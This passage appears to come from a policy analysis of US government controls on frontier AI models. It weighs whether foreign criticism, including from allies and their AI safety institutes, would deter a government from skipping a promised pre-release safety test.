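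Lutnick's published explanations don't mention foreign complaints, but officials rarely admit to giving way, and minutes of their discussions are not public. The complaints may have reinforced the commercial argument that Americans were already making, or persuaded Lutnick to settle a little sooner, though there is no direct evidence of either.

### Would the same critics object to a skipped test?

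Even if foreign criticism had ended the controls, that would be little evidence of how criticism would affect a government that skipped a promised safety test. The critics in June were complaining that they had lost a model they wanted. Many thought Washington had been too strict, and few thought it too lax. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models.

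Skipping a test would bring a new AI model to foreign customers sooner. A British hospital or French bank waiting for it might welcome this, and its government might hesitate to complain. In the simple model of the skipped test, other states had a 0.2 chance of acting, which accounted for 5.4 of the 8.8 units the government expected to lose if voters heard nothing. If interest in early access cut that chance to 0.05, other states would account for only 1.35 units and the expected loss would fall to 4.75, less than half of what the government gains by skipping the test.

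Dependent allies would also have to consider how Washington might respond. A foreign minister who complained that an American model was unsafe would give the US government a reason to withdraw it again, perhaps from foreigners first.

Allies also need access to a model to judge whether it is safe. Chatham House notes that the June controls shut out foreign AI safety institutes along with everyone else. ITPro has since reported that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time the institute had been left out of such tests. An ally that fears losing this access may keep its criticism private.

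Customers could still have a selfish reason to want careful testing, because a dangerous flaw found after release might lead the government to switch the model off. The June order weakened that reason. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before the department restricted it. Foreign buyers would gain more from testing if Washington promised them notice before withdrawing any model that had passed. They would then lose that protection whenever the government let a developer skip the test.
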